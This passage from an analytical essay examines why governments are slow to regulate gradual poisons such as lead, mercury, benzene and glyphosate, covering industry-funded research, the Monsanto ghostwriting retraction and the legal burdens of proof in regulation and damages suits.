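Flynn also lists indoor radon and damage to the ozone layer among the problems that received little effort relative to their size. Overall, the agency's programmes followed public opinion more closely than they followed the experts' rankings.

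This doesn't prove that public opinion caused the mismatch. GAO also blames the dozen or so environmental laws that the EPA enforces, because each sets its own standards and together they leave the agency little freedom to move money from one problem to another. In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, Richard Morgenstern (1987) also blames bureaucratic habits and poor data. But many of the environmental laws began as responses to public alarm. Congress passed the law for cleaning up abandoned waste dumps in 1980, two years after families at Love Canal in New York State learned that chemicals were leaking from a dump beneath their neighbourhood.

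The rankings measured the risk that remained under existing controls, so hazardous waste may have looked like a small problem partly because the government was already spending heavily on it. Cutting that spending because of the ranking could bring the danger back. According to LSU Law, the study later became "a cudgel" for people who wanted a cost-benefit test for every environmental protection.

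Governments have also acted on waste dumps, most of which leak slowly, so they do not always neglect gradual harm. Love Canal was a gradual disaster, unlike Bhopal, but it had a location, a date of discovery and angry residents who knew one another, all of which indoor air pollution lacks.

### Who is exposed

A national ranking can also hide a large risk to a small group, and some groups have less influence over government than others. Olson's theory covers the number of people affected and how much each has at stake, but influence also takes money, free time and usually a vote. Children cannot vote, and neither can the many American farm workers who are not citizens. Farm workers who complain about pesticides may also lose their jobs, and a fishing village that publicises the poison in its fish damages its own sales.

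The most exposed people in the three cases often belonged to such groups. At Minamata they were fishing families. In the studies that Bruce Lanphear's team pooled, children whose mothers had the least schooling had more than twice as much lead in their blood as those whose mothers had the most. Farm workers take in far more glyphosate than shoppers do, though whether it gives them cancer is still in dispute.

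It is harder to show that this inequality *caused* delay. Some of the better evidence comes from Flint, Michigan, a poor, mostly Black city that began taking its water from the Flint River in April 2014 to save money. Officials failed to treat the water to make it less corrosive, so it drew lead out of old pipes. Residents complained almost at once. In October 2014 the city let a General Motors engine plant change to another supply because the water was corroding engine parts, but residents had to wait another year. The comparison isn't perfect, because a rusty engine part is easier to notice than lead in a child, and supplying one factory was easier than supplying a city. Still, officials had a visible warning about the water and acted on it for the company first.

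Inequality can't fully explain why governments are slow to act on gradual poisoning, because wealthy people have also breathed and eaten these poisons for years. Leaded petrol polluted the air of every large American city, including the areas where senators lived. In a national survey that Kathryn Mahaffey and colleagues analysed in 2009, American women with higher incomes tended to have more mercury in their blood because they ate more fish. Wealthy people's political influence did little to protect them while they didn't know about the harm.

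### Laws without disasters and disasters without laws

Some of the most important environmental laws did not follow a mass poisoning. Sunderland and Wagner trace the creation of the EPA in 1970 to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. Millions of Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and President Nixon said it showed "the concern of people of all walks of life", according to the Wilson Quarterly (1987). Congress passed a much stronger Clean Air Act that December, and the EPA used it three years later to limit lead in petrol. An oil spill off California and a fire on a polluted river in Ohio had attracted attention in 1969, but neither involved lead. Governments also agreed to protect the ozone layer before anyone could identify large numbers of victims.

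These cases fit Wilson's theory better than Kingdon's account of focusing events. Carson and the organisers of Earth Day roused a scattered public, and politicians then competed for its support. A disaster may take the place of such campaigning or make it easier, but governments can act without one.

Disasters often fail to produce laws. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of American school shootings, which dominate the news but seldom change policy, because both sides already have firm positions and rush to promote their own explanations. They also cite research suggesting that a single event rarely makes change possible, and that experience of several events usually matters more. When a legislature does act, it may only give more money to existing programmes.

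The broadest test is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), which compared natural disasters in 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with later changes in each country's policies for reducing disaster risk. Countries that had suffered more than usual did not improve their policies more, whether the researchers counted disasters, deaths, people affected or economic losses. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative. Australia, for example, had nearly three times its usual rate of deaths and Canada had less than half, yet policy hardly changed in either country.

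This is good evidence against the idea that disasters reliably lead to better prevention, but it has limits. Governments scored their own policies from 1 to 5, and officials may be more honest about their failings after a disaster, which would hide real progress. A single important law could also have little effect on an average over 22 kinds of activity. Most importantly, the study did not record whether anyone had a proposal ready when disaster struck, which is central to Kingdon's explanation. The American drug bill had been pending for four years before the sulfanilamide deaths. After the deaths at Bayway in 1924, the Surgeon General had no power to stop the sale of leaded petrol, and Congress seems to have had no bill before it that would have given him that power.

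## How manufacturers shape the evidence

A government that acts before a disaster has to rely on research, so a company that influences the research also influences what the government knows. Companies have less of this influence when harm is sudden. A supervisor at Bayway blamed the deaths there on overwork, but reporters could still count the dead. Counting the children who had lost a few IQ points required a study, and for about forty years the manufacturers paid for nearly all the studies of leaded petrol.

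### The Kettering Laboratory

Robert Kehoe kept studying lead for the manufacturers after the Surgeon General's committee cleared leaded petrol in 1926. Charles Kettering of General Motors (GM) set up a laboratory for him in Cincinnati, with an initial gift of $130,000 from GM, DuPont and the Ethyl Corporation. Kehoe was also Ethyl's medical director, and Needleman and Gee say he later became an officer of GM and a consultant to DuPont.

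Their chapter says in one place that the industry funded all research on tetraethyl lead (TEL) for the next 40 years, and in another that there was "virtually no independent research". The second claim is safer, but either way officials had hardly anyone outside the industry to ask. Kehoe told a Senate committee in 1966 that he had had more responsibility than anyone else in the country for developing the evidence, and he offered this as a qualification.

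The companies could benefit from this arrangement without anyone falsifying a result. Kehoe's sponsors had a serious problem with poisoned workers, and his research helped make their factories safer. But they had no commercial reason to find out whether exhaust made children slower to learn, and he didn't investigate the question.

In 1958 Ethyl asked the US Public Health Service to accept 4 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon of petrol instead of 3. The committee that considered the request regretted that the service had never done the research on leaded petrol's effects that was recommended in 1926. It approved the increase anyway, partly because without that research it had no evidence of harm.

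The industry didn't have to block public research to achieve this. The government was free to fund its own studies, but it was easy to leave the research to companies that were willing to pay for it.

### The 1936 order against criticism

The manufacturers also kept the word "lead" out of the Ethyl Corporation's name and its sales literature. When GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals, Bureau staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in internal letters. The Bureau's chief chemist objected to the censorship, and his director replied that leaving out "lead" wasn't so bad because the word tended to prejudice people.

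Rival fuel companies had the money and a motive to tell drivers about the lead, but in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol. The order described the fuel as "entirely safe" for motorists and the general public, according to the historian Bill Kovarik, who quotes it in a panel for Needleman and Gee's chapter.

The Commission had a legitimate interest in false advertising, and one of the descriptions it prohibited, "a poisonous dope", was not a careful summary of the science. But "entirely safe" went much further than the 1926 committee's cautious report. Scientists could still criticise the fuel after the order, but it silenced the critics who could best afford to advertise.

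Ethyl also put pressure on dealers by refusing to let them wholesale its additive if they cut prices or used alcohol or benzene in their other fuels. By then most American petrol contained the additive, so few dealers could do without it. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case in 1937 and won in the Supreme Court in 1940, and Ethyl had to supply any customer who met basic technical standards. Within about a year of each other, one part of the federal government had vouched for the product's safety and another had challenged the way Ethyl sold it. The antitrust case was about prices and competition, and the businesses involved knew that Ethyl had harmed them.

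### Henderson, Patterson and Needleman

Yandell Henderson, the Yale physiologist who opposed leaded petrol in 1925, had turned down GM's invitation to study TEL. He also refused to join the Bureau of Mines' investigation because GM was paying for it. Soon afterwards he lost a long-standing contract with the Bureau and another with Standard Oil. Needleman and Gee call this harassment. The timing supports them, although a company might also drop a consultant who has publicly refused to work on its terms.

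Clair Patterson published a paper on lead contamination in 1965. By his own account, representatives of the lead additive industry then visited him and offered research money, which he understood as an attempt to buy favourable results. He refused. The Public Health Service then declined to renew a contract he had held for years, and the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry body, stopped funding his work. In 1971 the National Research Council left him off a panel on lead in the air, though few people knew more about the subject.

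Herbert Needleman, who told this story in a 2000 memoir, also reported that trustees of the California Institute of Technology pressed Patterson's department to dismiss him. Much of the evidence comes from Patterson and Needleman, and neither had direct knowledge of why the Public Health Service made its decision. If the aim was to stop Patterson's research, it failed, because he kept his post, found other funding and published his measurements of lead in Greenland's ice in 1969.

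Needleman's own case is better documented because it ended in formal hearings. In 1990 the US Justice Department asked him to give evidence in a lawsuit over lead waste at Midvale, Utah. The opposing companies hired two psychologists, Sandra Scarr and Claire Ernhart, who spent two days in his laboratory examining the data from his 1979 study of children's teeth. The parties settled before trial. In 1991 Scarr and Ernhart complained to the National Institutes of Health that Needleman had selected children and analyses in a way that produced the result he wanted.

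Needleman's employer, the University of Pittsburgh, held an inquiry and then a full hearing, which he insisted should be open to the public. In 1992 the hearing board unanimously found no scientific misconduct. The federal Office of Research Integrity came to the same conclusion in 1994, though it found errors in how he had reported his methods, and he published a correction.

Ernhart had been criticising the study for about ten years, and some of her objections were reasonable. Scientists should also be willing to show their data to people who doubt them. But she and Scarr got access to these data because companies facing a large bill for lead pollution were paying them, and an accusation of misconduct, unlike ordinary criticism, threatens a scientist's career. Needleman spent about three years defending himself, which may have discouraged younger researchers from studying lead.

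The accusation came too late to affect leaded petrol, which had nearly disappeared from American filling stations by 1991. It mattered more for old paint and contaminated land, where companies could still save money if courts doubted that low doses did harm.

### The Monsanto review

In 2000 Gary Williams of New York Medical College, Robert Kroes of the University of Utrecht and Ian Munro of a Canadian consultancy published a long review of the safety of Monsanto's Roundup in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people under present and expected conditions of use. In their acknowledgements they thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions", but they named nobody from the company as an author.

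In 2017 a lawsuit by people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma made Monsanto's internal emails public. In a 2015 email, the Monsanto executive William Heydens discussed producing a new paper cheaply by having company staff write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that he reminded his colleagues they had handled the 2000 review the same way. The researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who later asked the journal to retract the review, wrote in Undark (2025) that employees had also congratulated one another on "writing" it.

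This is strong evidence, since Heydens had been involved in the original paper. It doesn't establish how much the company wrote, because he was loosely describing something that had happened 15 years earlier. New York Medical College looked into it in 2017 and found no evidence that Williams had broken its rule against putting his name to a ghostwritten paper. Pacific Standard's *Inside the Academic Journal That Corporations Love* also found the charge unconvincing, even though it was mainly about the journal's closeness to industry. Kroes and Munro have died, and Williams has not publicly explained who wrote what. Most likely, Monsanto's staff drafted a substantial part of the review and the three authors accepted it as their own.

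In a 2025 paper, *The afterlife of a ghostwritten paper*, Kaurov and Oreskes traced what happened to the review afterwards. The review was among the 0.1 percent most cited articles on glyphosate. Researchers, policy documents and Wikipedia articles went on citing it after 2017 without mentioning the emails. A review of this kind can be more influential than the studies it summarises, since a busy official or doctor may read only the review.

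Kaurov and Oreskes wrote to the journal on 25 July 2025. Martin van den Berg, one of its two chief editors, told Retraction Watch that nobody had complained to him directly before and that he could have retracted the paper as early as 2017. In his retraction notice, which appeared online in November, he objected mainly that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the paper without being named as authors. He also criticised the authors for basing their conclusions about cancer on the company's unpublished studies when other studies existed. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes a further concern about the authors' potential conflicts of interest.

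The notice took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. Scientists still disagree about that, as PBS News reported in *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (5 December 2026).

### The campaign to reverse the retraction

In July 2026 the consultant Christopher Borgert and 65 co-authors called for the journal to reinstate the review. *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) calls the retraction censorship. It argues that van den Berg identified no scientific error or fraud, that the medical college had already dismissed the ghostwriting claim, and that European regulators had found the review's disclosure of Monsanto's role clear.

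They have a good answer to one of van den Berg's criticisms. The unpublished studies that the review omitted belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not have supplied them, and the review said so. They also note that regulators who later saw all the data reached similar conclusions. That bears on whether the review was right, but van den Berg's main complaint was about who wrote it. A journal can reasonably withdraw a paper that misled readers about its authorship, even if the paper's conclusions are correct.

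But the journal could have chosen a milder remedy. In 2018 three other glyphosate papers by Williams received long corrections because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or its involvement, but they were not retracted.

Borgert has worked for Monsanto and its current owner, Bayer. In Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), he said that Monsanto had no part in the editorial. He had paid more than $6,400 to make it free to read, and said he hoped Bayer or somebody else would repay him. When the interviewer asked about the arrangement Heydens had described, Borgert said the Monsanto scientists probably should have been authors. He still doubted that this was "ghostwriting", because the paper had acknowledged them.

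Ten of the 66 signatories disclosed jobs, consulting or legal work connected with glyphosate in the previous five years. Others had a professional stake that a disclosure form doesn't capture. Helmut Greim, for example, led a 2015 review of glyphosate that the editorial cites in support and that is now itself under investigation. The current editor of the journal that published Greim's review also signed, as did the man who edited the journal from 1987 to 2025. These ties don't make the signatories' arguments wrong, but several of them had taken part in the kind of publishing they were defending.

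The editorial itself misattributed a Retraction Watch article to "M. Mozart", apparently the photographer whose picture illustrated the article. Two weeks later Borgert and colleagues published a correction deleting the reference, which did not affect their argument.

Borgert had posted a version of the editorial online in April, so both replies could appear before its formal publication. Van den Berg ruled out reversing the decision and said any suggestion that he had not acted independently was "mud smearing and bullying". Kaurov, Oreskes and their colleague Jason MacLean wrote that the editorial defended one ghostwritten paper by citing other ghostwritten papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026).

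They have also pressed for the retraction of Greim's review and of a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland on whether glyphosate damages genes. Heydens's email had suggested Greim, Kier and Kirkland as possible names for the new paper. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, was investigating both articles in June 2026. Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote his. One of Greim's co-authors stands by their review, and Bayer points out that the review openly listed a Monsanto employee as an author.

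Bayer argues in *Why the improper retraction of a 25-year paper matters for science* that the 2000 review had no effect on regulators, because they assess the original studies. This is probably true of the review's direct effect on their decisions, but it's harder to say of the later papers, since a 2018 document by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cites both of those under investigation. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026) summarises a *Mother Jones* magazine report on an internal EPA memo. According to the magazine, the agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote an influential 2013 paper, presumably Kier and Kirkland's, and kept relying on it without telling the public.

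### How much funding changes results

Lawsuits have produced much of what outsiders know about these practices. Krimsky (2018) lists lead, asbestos, tobacco and vinyl chloride among the products whose makers had to hand over internal files. But these files come from companies that were sued, and the lawyers publicise the worst pages. Researchers have to compare many studies to find out whether funding affects results more generally.

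The best evidence that funding affects findings comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers comparing sponsored and independent studies of drugs and devices for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely to find that the product worked. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34 percent more likely to draw a favourable conclusion. By the usual checks on method, they were no worse than the others. Their more favourable results may have come from choices that those checks don't cover, such as testing a new drug against a weak alternative.

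The review had too few data to say whether sponsorship affects findings about side effects, which would be the closer comparison for lead or glyphosate. There is reason to expect a larger problem with such findings, because a small or careless study is more likely to miss an effect. That may work against a company testing a drug, which usually hopes to find an effect, but it helps a company that hopes to find no harm from its pesticide.

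In research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, results differed widely by source of funding. In 2005, Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted the studies of low doses in animals. Of the 104 funded by governments, 94 reported an effect, while none of the 11 funded by companies did. Many of the studies that found no effect had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A imitates. Researchers could have chosen that strain for innocent reasons, but it made a negative result likely.

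Charles Benbrook (2019) made a similar comparison for glyphosate, using tests of whether it damages genetic material. The EPA had relied mostly on unpublished tests commissioned by manufacturers, and 99 percent of those found no damage. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had relied mostly on published tests, and 83 of 118 found damage.

Funding can't explain all of that difference. The company tests mostly used pure glyphosate, while many of the published ones used commercial mixtures, which may be more toxic to cells. The two groups also used different kinds of test. Journals tend to prefer positive results, so laboratories that found no damage may not have published. Borgert argues more broadly that universities reward scientists who discover harm and offer little to those who run a careful study and find none. He is right that this is a bias, but university scientists who find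 no harm don't risk losing a product, as a company that finds harm does.

Benbrook has also been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto. So have MacLean and Christopher Portier, who reanalysed the rodent studies. Readers who discount Greim's review because a Monsanto employee helped to write it should be equally careful with these three. In each case, the best protection against bias is to have someone without a stake repeat the analysis.

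Regulators can't ignore company research, because the law requires companies to test their own pesticides. Bayer says that developing a new product can take $300 million and twelve years, and that taxpayers should not have to pay for it. That seems fair, but a company could pay for the tests without choosing the laboratory, designing the study or controlling who sees the results.

In the 1970s American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested products for Monsanto and many other firms, had been inventing data. Regulators made companies repeat many of the tests, including some on glyphosate, and introduced strict rules on record-keeping and inspection. As a result, it is probably harder to fabricate data in a company's safety study today than in much university research. The rules have less influence over which questions a company investigates.

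### Whether Kehoe deceived the public

Scholars disagree about how to judge Kehoe. In *Deceit and Denial* (2002), Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner argue that the lead industry knowingly misled the public and that Kehoe's laboratory was its main scientific defence. The environmental scientist Jerome Nriagu (1998) put more weight on the paradigm Kehoe worked within, which Nriagu summed up as "show me the data". Kehoe considered moderate exposure harmless and expected critics to prove otherwise before anyone restricted the fuel.

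Much of Kehoe's behaviour is consistent with an honest mistake. He published his measurements, looked for a better comparison group when critics attacked his first one, and recommended Patterson's hostile paper for publication. In 1925 he said that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol if anybody showed that it endangered the public, which would have been a considerable risk to take if he knew that it did.

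On the other hand, he was too confident for someone who had never studied children, and he had an obvious financial reason not to study them. He also kept reassuring the public after Patterson had explained why typical levels of lead were not natural. This looks more like motivated reasoning than lying, though the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. The evidence of deceit is much stronger for GM, which publicly denied that alternatives to lead existed while discussing them privately, and for Chisso, which hid its own doctor's experiment on cats at Minamata.

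If Kehoe was sincere, stricter rules against false statements would not have helped. His work needed competition from scientists with other sponsors. Patterson came across the problem by accident, though the 1926 committee had asked for public research that might have found it decades earlier.

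## Burdens of proof in regulation and in court

Robert Kehoe expected anyone who wanted to restrict leaded petrol to prove that it was harmful, whereas Yandell Henderson had wanted its makers to prove that it was harmless. In law, the burden of proof determines who must show what before a product is allowed or restricted, or before damages are awarded.

Few laws explicitly distinguish between sudden and gradual harm. Most require proof, which is easy to supply when five refinery workers die within days of one another but very hard when a city's children each lose a few IQ points. The same rule can therefore protect people much better against sudden harm than against gradual harm.

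### Leaded petrol and the word "endanger"

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let EPA restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", a power the Surgeon General had lacked in 1925. In November 1973, after a court had given it 30 days to decide, EPA told refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

The Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and other companies challenged the rule in court. Two of the three judges who first heard the case sided with them, but the full D.C. Circuit reheard it with nine judges and upheld the rule by one vote in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

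The companies argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it. He reasoned that danger depended on both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so a small chance of grave injury could justify a rule as well as a large chance of slight injury could. The court held that EPA's finding of a "significant risk" to the health of city children was enough to justify the rule.

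Wright also explained why EPA could not have offered certainty. People had been breathing lead at then-current levels for 20 years at most, and the effects might take a lifetime to appear. Everyone was exposed, so researchers had no proper comparison group. Lead also came from food and old paint, and researchers could not ethically speed up their work by giving people toxic doses. Wright concluded that "awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation."

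Ethyl also argued that EPA could restrict exhaust lead only if it was dangerous by itself. Wright gave a hypothetical case in which exhaust put 30 micrograms of lead into each decilitre of a person's blood and food added another 30. By the standards of the time, either amount alone was harmless, but the total was a definite threat. If EPA had to judge each source separately, it could never restrict either.

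The ruling came three years before Herbert Needleman published his study of children's teeth, which experts were still arguing about in 1983. If the companies had won, EPA would have had to wait for evidence of that kind, and then for experts to stop arguing about it.

But the decision depended on the word "endanger". Another section of the same Act, on national air quality standards, required an "adverse effect" on health, which Wright read as demanding proof of actual harm. In 1977 Congress settled the matter in EPA's favour by changing the wording in several sections to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger". Wright's majority had also given EPA's reading of the law "great deference". In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in this way, so EPA might find the same case harder to win today under an equally vague law.

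### The benzene ruling

In 1980 the US Supreme Court demanded more proof from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Benzene, a chemical in petrol and many solvents, causes leukaemia in workers who breathe a lot of it.

OSHA had very little evidence about the risk at 10 ppm. A study by Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would be expected. The three had apparently never been exposed to more than 9 ppm, but they had probably worked with other dangerous chemicals too. OSHA relied instead on its general policy for substances that cause cancer. It assumed that every dose carried some risk unless industry proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as companies could manage.

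Five of the nine justices rejected the new limit, though not all for the same reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the main opinion that OSHA had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not posed a *significant* risk. A workplace, like driving, could be safe without being free of all risk. As a rough guide, he thought that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might want to do something about a one-in-a-thousand chance.

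Stevens had a good argument for strict proof. Thousands of workplace substances were known or suspected carcinogens, and OSHA's policy would have let the agency impose enormous costs for each one, however small the risk. Some oil refiners would have had to spend about $82,000 per worker protected. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers.

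The industry's upper estimate of two deaths every six years comes to 15 deaths over a 45-year working life, or one worker in 2,000. That is still half the risk that Stevens had used as an example of a significant one.

OSHA then did the calculations, and its *Benzene* (1987) restored the limit of 1 ppm. According to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), the agency now predicted ten deaths per 1,000 workers even at the lower limit, and this time the rule stood.

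*Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, a paper from the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, estimated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia. It concluded that judges should accept strong evidence of a risk even when the evidence is incomplete. The wide range also supports Stevens, since it shows how little anyone knew about the effect of low doses.

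Strict requirements for proof are one of several reasons OSHA has been slow to regulate. GAO found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a new standard.

### Chemicals already on the market

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was the main US law for most industrial chemicals outside the workplace. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when it took effect, and Congress let companies keep selling them without testing. EPA could order tests, but it usually had to show first that a chemical might be dangerous, which was difficult without tests. To restrict a chemical, it had to show that the risk was unreasonable given the costs, and then choose the least burdensome remedy.

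In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned most uses of asbestos. There was no serious doubt that asbestos caused cancer, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because EPA had not shown that milder measures would fail. The agency did not propose to ban another existing chemical under the same part of the law for 25 years. A company with an old product therefore had little reason to find out whether it did slow damage, because the product could stay on sale as long as nobody knew.

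Congress rewrote the law in 2016. EPA must now review existing chemicals in order of priority and meet deadlines, and it can order tests more easily. It must ignore cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, but it still considers cost when choosing what to do about the risk. In March 2024, 35 years after it first tried to ban asbestos, EPA banned chrysotile, the only type that American companies still imported. But EPA still bears the burden of proof, and it can review only a few dozen of the many thousands of chemicals at a time.

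The European Union made companies responsible for supplying more of the evidence. Under the REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a firm that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical each year must register it and supply safety data. This applies to old chemicals as well as new ones, and officials summarise it as "no data, no market". The rule removes much of the advantage companies had in not knowing whether their chemicals were harmful, but it doesn't make them prove that the chemicals are harmless. Firms that sell small quantities need to do few tests, German officials have found gaps in many of the files, and governments must usually still show an unacceptable risk before they restrict a chemical.

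For decades, pesticide makers in Europe and the United States have had to supply data before they can sell their products. Glyphosate went through that process, and scientists still disagree about what the studies show. Requiring data is better than having none, but someone still has to decide what to do when the data are ambiguous and come mostly from the manufacturer.

### Mercury from power plants

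Even when an agency can show a risk, a court or a later government may ask whether reducing it is worth the money. Coal-fired power plants were the largest American source of mercury emissions, and the Clean Air Act required EPA to regulate their toxic pollution if this was "appropriate and necessary". EPA set limits in 2012 and estimated that they would cost $9.6 billion a year. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, EPA estimated the benefits at $4 million to $6 million a year from reducing the toxic pollutants and $37 billion to $90 billion from everything else. Most of the larger figure came from fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease and would be removed by the same equipment.

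The mercury figure was small because EPA had put a dollar value on only one effect, the IQ lost by children whose families ate freshwater fish they had caught themselves. It expected about 240,000 children to gain 0.002 IQ points each, or roughly 500 points in total, with each point worth about $10,000 in future earnings. The estimate left out fish bought in shops and any harm that mercury does to adults' hearts.

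In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that EPA should have considered cost before deciding whether to regulate at all. Justice Antonin Scalia, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2015), thought it irrational to make companies spend billions "in return for a few dollars" of benefits. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Implications of Michigan v. EPA for Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants* compares his figures with those of Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented. Scalia put the costs at no less than 1,600 times the benefits, while Kagan found that the benefits exceeded the costs by as much as $80 billion a year. Both used EPA's analysis, but Scalia left out the benefits of reducing particle pollution. The Court did not decide whether EPA could count them in future, as Legal Planet's *MATS Rules Declared Invalid in Michigan v. EPA, 5-4* (2015) noted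 on the day of the ruling.

A calculation that includes all of a mercury rule's costs but leaves out the health benefits of reducing particles cannot show whether the rule is worth having. A person spared a heart attack benefits whichever section of the Act was responsible. One argument for leaving those benefits out is that Congress wrote separate rules for particles, and an agency that counts them under a mercury law could use a minor pollutant to justify a rule that is really about something else.

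The limits stayed in force while EPA reconsidered them, and most companies soon installed the equipment. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), mercury emissions from coal plants were 90 percent lower by 2021 than before the rule, partly because some plants closed. In 2024 EPA tightened the standards for particles and for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. In February 2026, under President Trump, it repealed those changes and restored the 2012 limits.

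*Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) compares what EPA counted in 2024 and 2026. The table adds the figures from the *Michigan* case.

| Decision | Costs with a price | Benefits with a price |
|---|---|---|
| **2012 limits, toxic pollutants only** | $9.6 billion a year | $4–6 million a year |
| **2012 limits, particles and other benefits included** | $9.6 billion a year | $37–90 billion a year |
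| **2024 tightening** | $790 million over ten years | $390 million over ten years, from cleaner air and less carbon dioxide |
| **2026 repeal** | None | $670 million over ten years, in savings for power companies |

EPA expects the repeal to raise mercury emissions from power plants by 23 percent, or about 1,400 pounds, in 2030. It did not assign a dollar value to the extra mercury, and this time it did not assign one to the particles or the carbon dioxide either. It cited uncertainty as the reason.

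The agency has a reasonable case for the repeal. It had not put a monetary value on the mercury in 2024 either, and the benefits it did value then were only half the costs. Its earlier review had also found that the remaining risk under the 2012 limits was low. But leaving an uncertain harm out of a cost-benefit comparison has the same effect as valuing it at zero. Estimates of chronic harm are nearly always uncertain, while a power company can usually say quite precisely what a filter costs.

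Environmental groups and a coalition of states challenged the repeal in March 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* reported in June that the D.C. Circuit had combined the two cases and that the parties had not yet filed their main arguments.

### When to wait for proof

Wright's idea that danger combines probability and severity can be expressed as expected harm. If a substance has a 10 percent chance of doing $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million. A restriction that costs $50 million is then worthwhile, even though the substance is probably harmless. If the restriction costs $200 million, it is better to wait for more evidence.

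A long delay between exposure and illness strengthens the case for acting early. When a product causes sudden injuries, a government can wait until they appear and still stop them soon afterwards. When a carcinogen takes twenty years to cause cancer, many future victims have already received a harmful dose by the time the first cases appear.

People who favour strict proof reply that researchers can produce a worrying result for almost any chemical if they run enough tests. Some warnings have turned out to be false alarms, and an agency that investigates every warning will have less time for the serious ones. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has also argued that a precautionary principle that prohibits any risk would rule out most restrictions too, because the replacement may be dangerous. This is a problem for a ban on glyphosate, since some farmers would probably switch to more poisonous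 weedkillers.

It seems sensible to require less proof when everyone is exposed and the damage is permanent, as with lead, and more when a restriction would be costly or the substitutes are worse.

### Probability of causation in damages suits

A regulator can act on behalf of a whole population, but a person who sues for damages normally has to show that the product caused his or her own illness. In American civil courts the standard is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50 percent. This is seldom a problem after a sudden poisoning, because not much else makes a group of workers hallucinate and die in the same week. With a common disease, nobody can tell which patients the product harmed, so lawyers often rely on the relative risk (RR) from studies of large groups. The probability that exposure caused a given patient's illness is then:

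(RR − 1) ÷ RR

Luoping Zhang's team put the relative risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma among heavy users of glyphosate at about 1.4. Suppose that this is correct and that glyphosate is the cause, though both are disputed. About 20 in 1,000 people who never used it will get the disease at some point in their lives, compared with 28 in 1,000 heavy users. Glyphosate would then have caused 8 of those 28 cases, or 29 percent, which matches the result from the formula (0.4 ÷ 1.4 = 0.29).

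Each of the 28 patients therefore has a 29 percent chance of being one of the eight whose cancer the company caused. If they have no other evidence, all 28 lose and the company pays nothing. Even a relative risk of 1.75, the top of the team's confidence interval, would raise each patient's chance to only 43 percent.

| Relative risk | Probability that exposure caused a given case |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
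| 1.4 | 29% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |

The rule can also be unfair to companies. At a relative risk of 3, every exposed patient can pass the test, including the third who would have fallen ill anyway. Overall, though, it favours makers of products that slightly raise many people's risk of a common disease, as diffuse harms usually do.

Using the formula this way is open to objection because it describes an average patient, while the person in court may have sprayed far more than most or may have no other risk factors. Doctors can also try to rule out other causes, though this doesn't help much with lymphoma, because most cases have no known cause.

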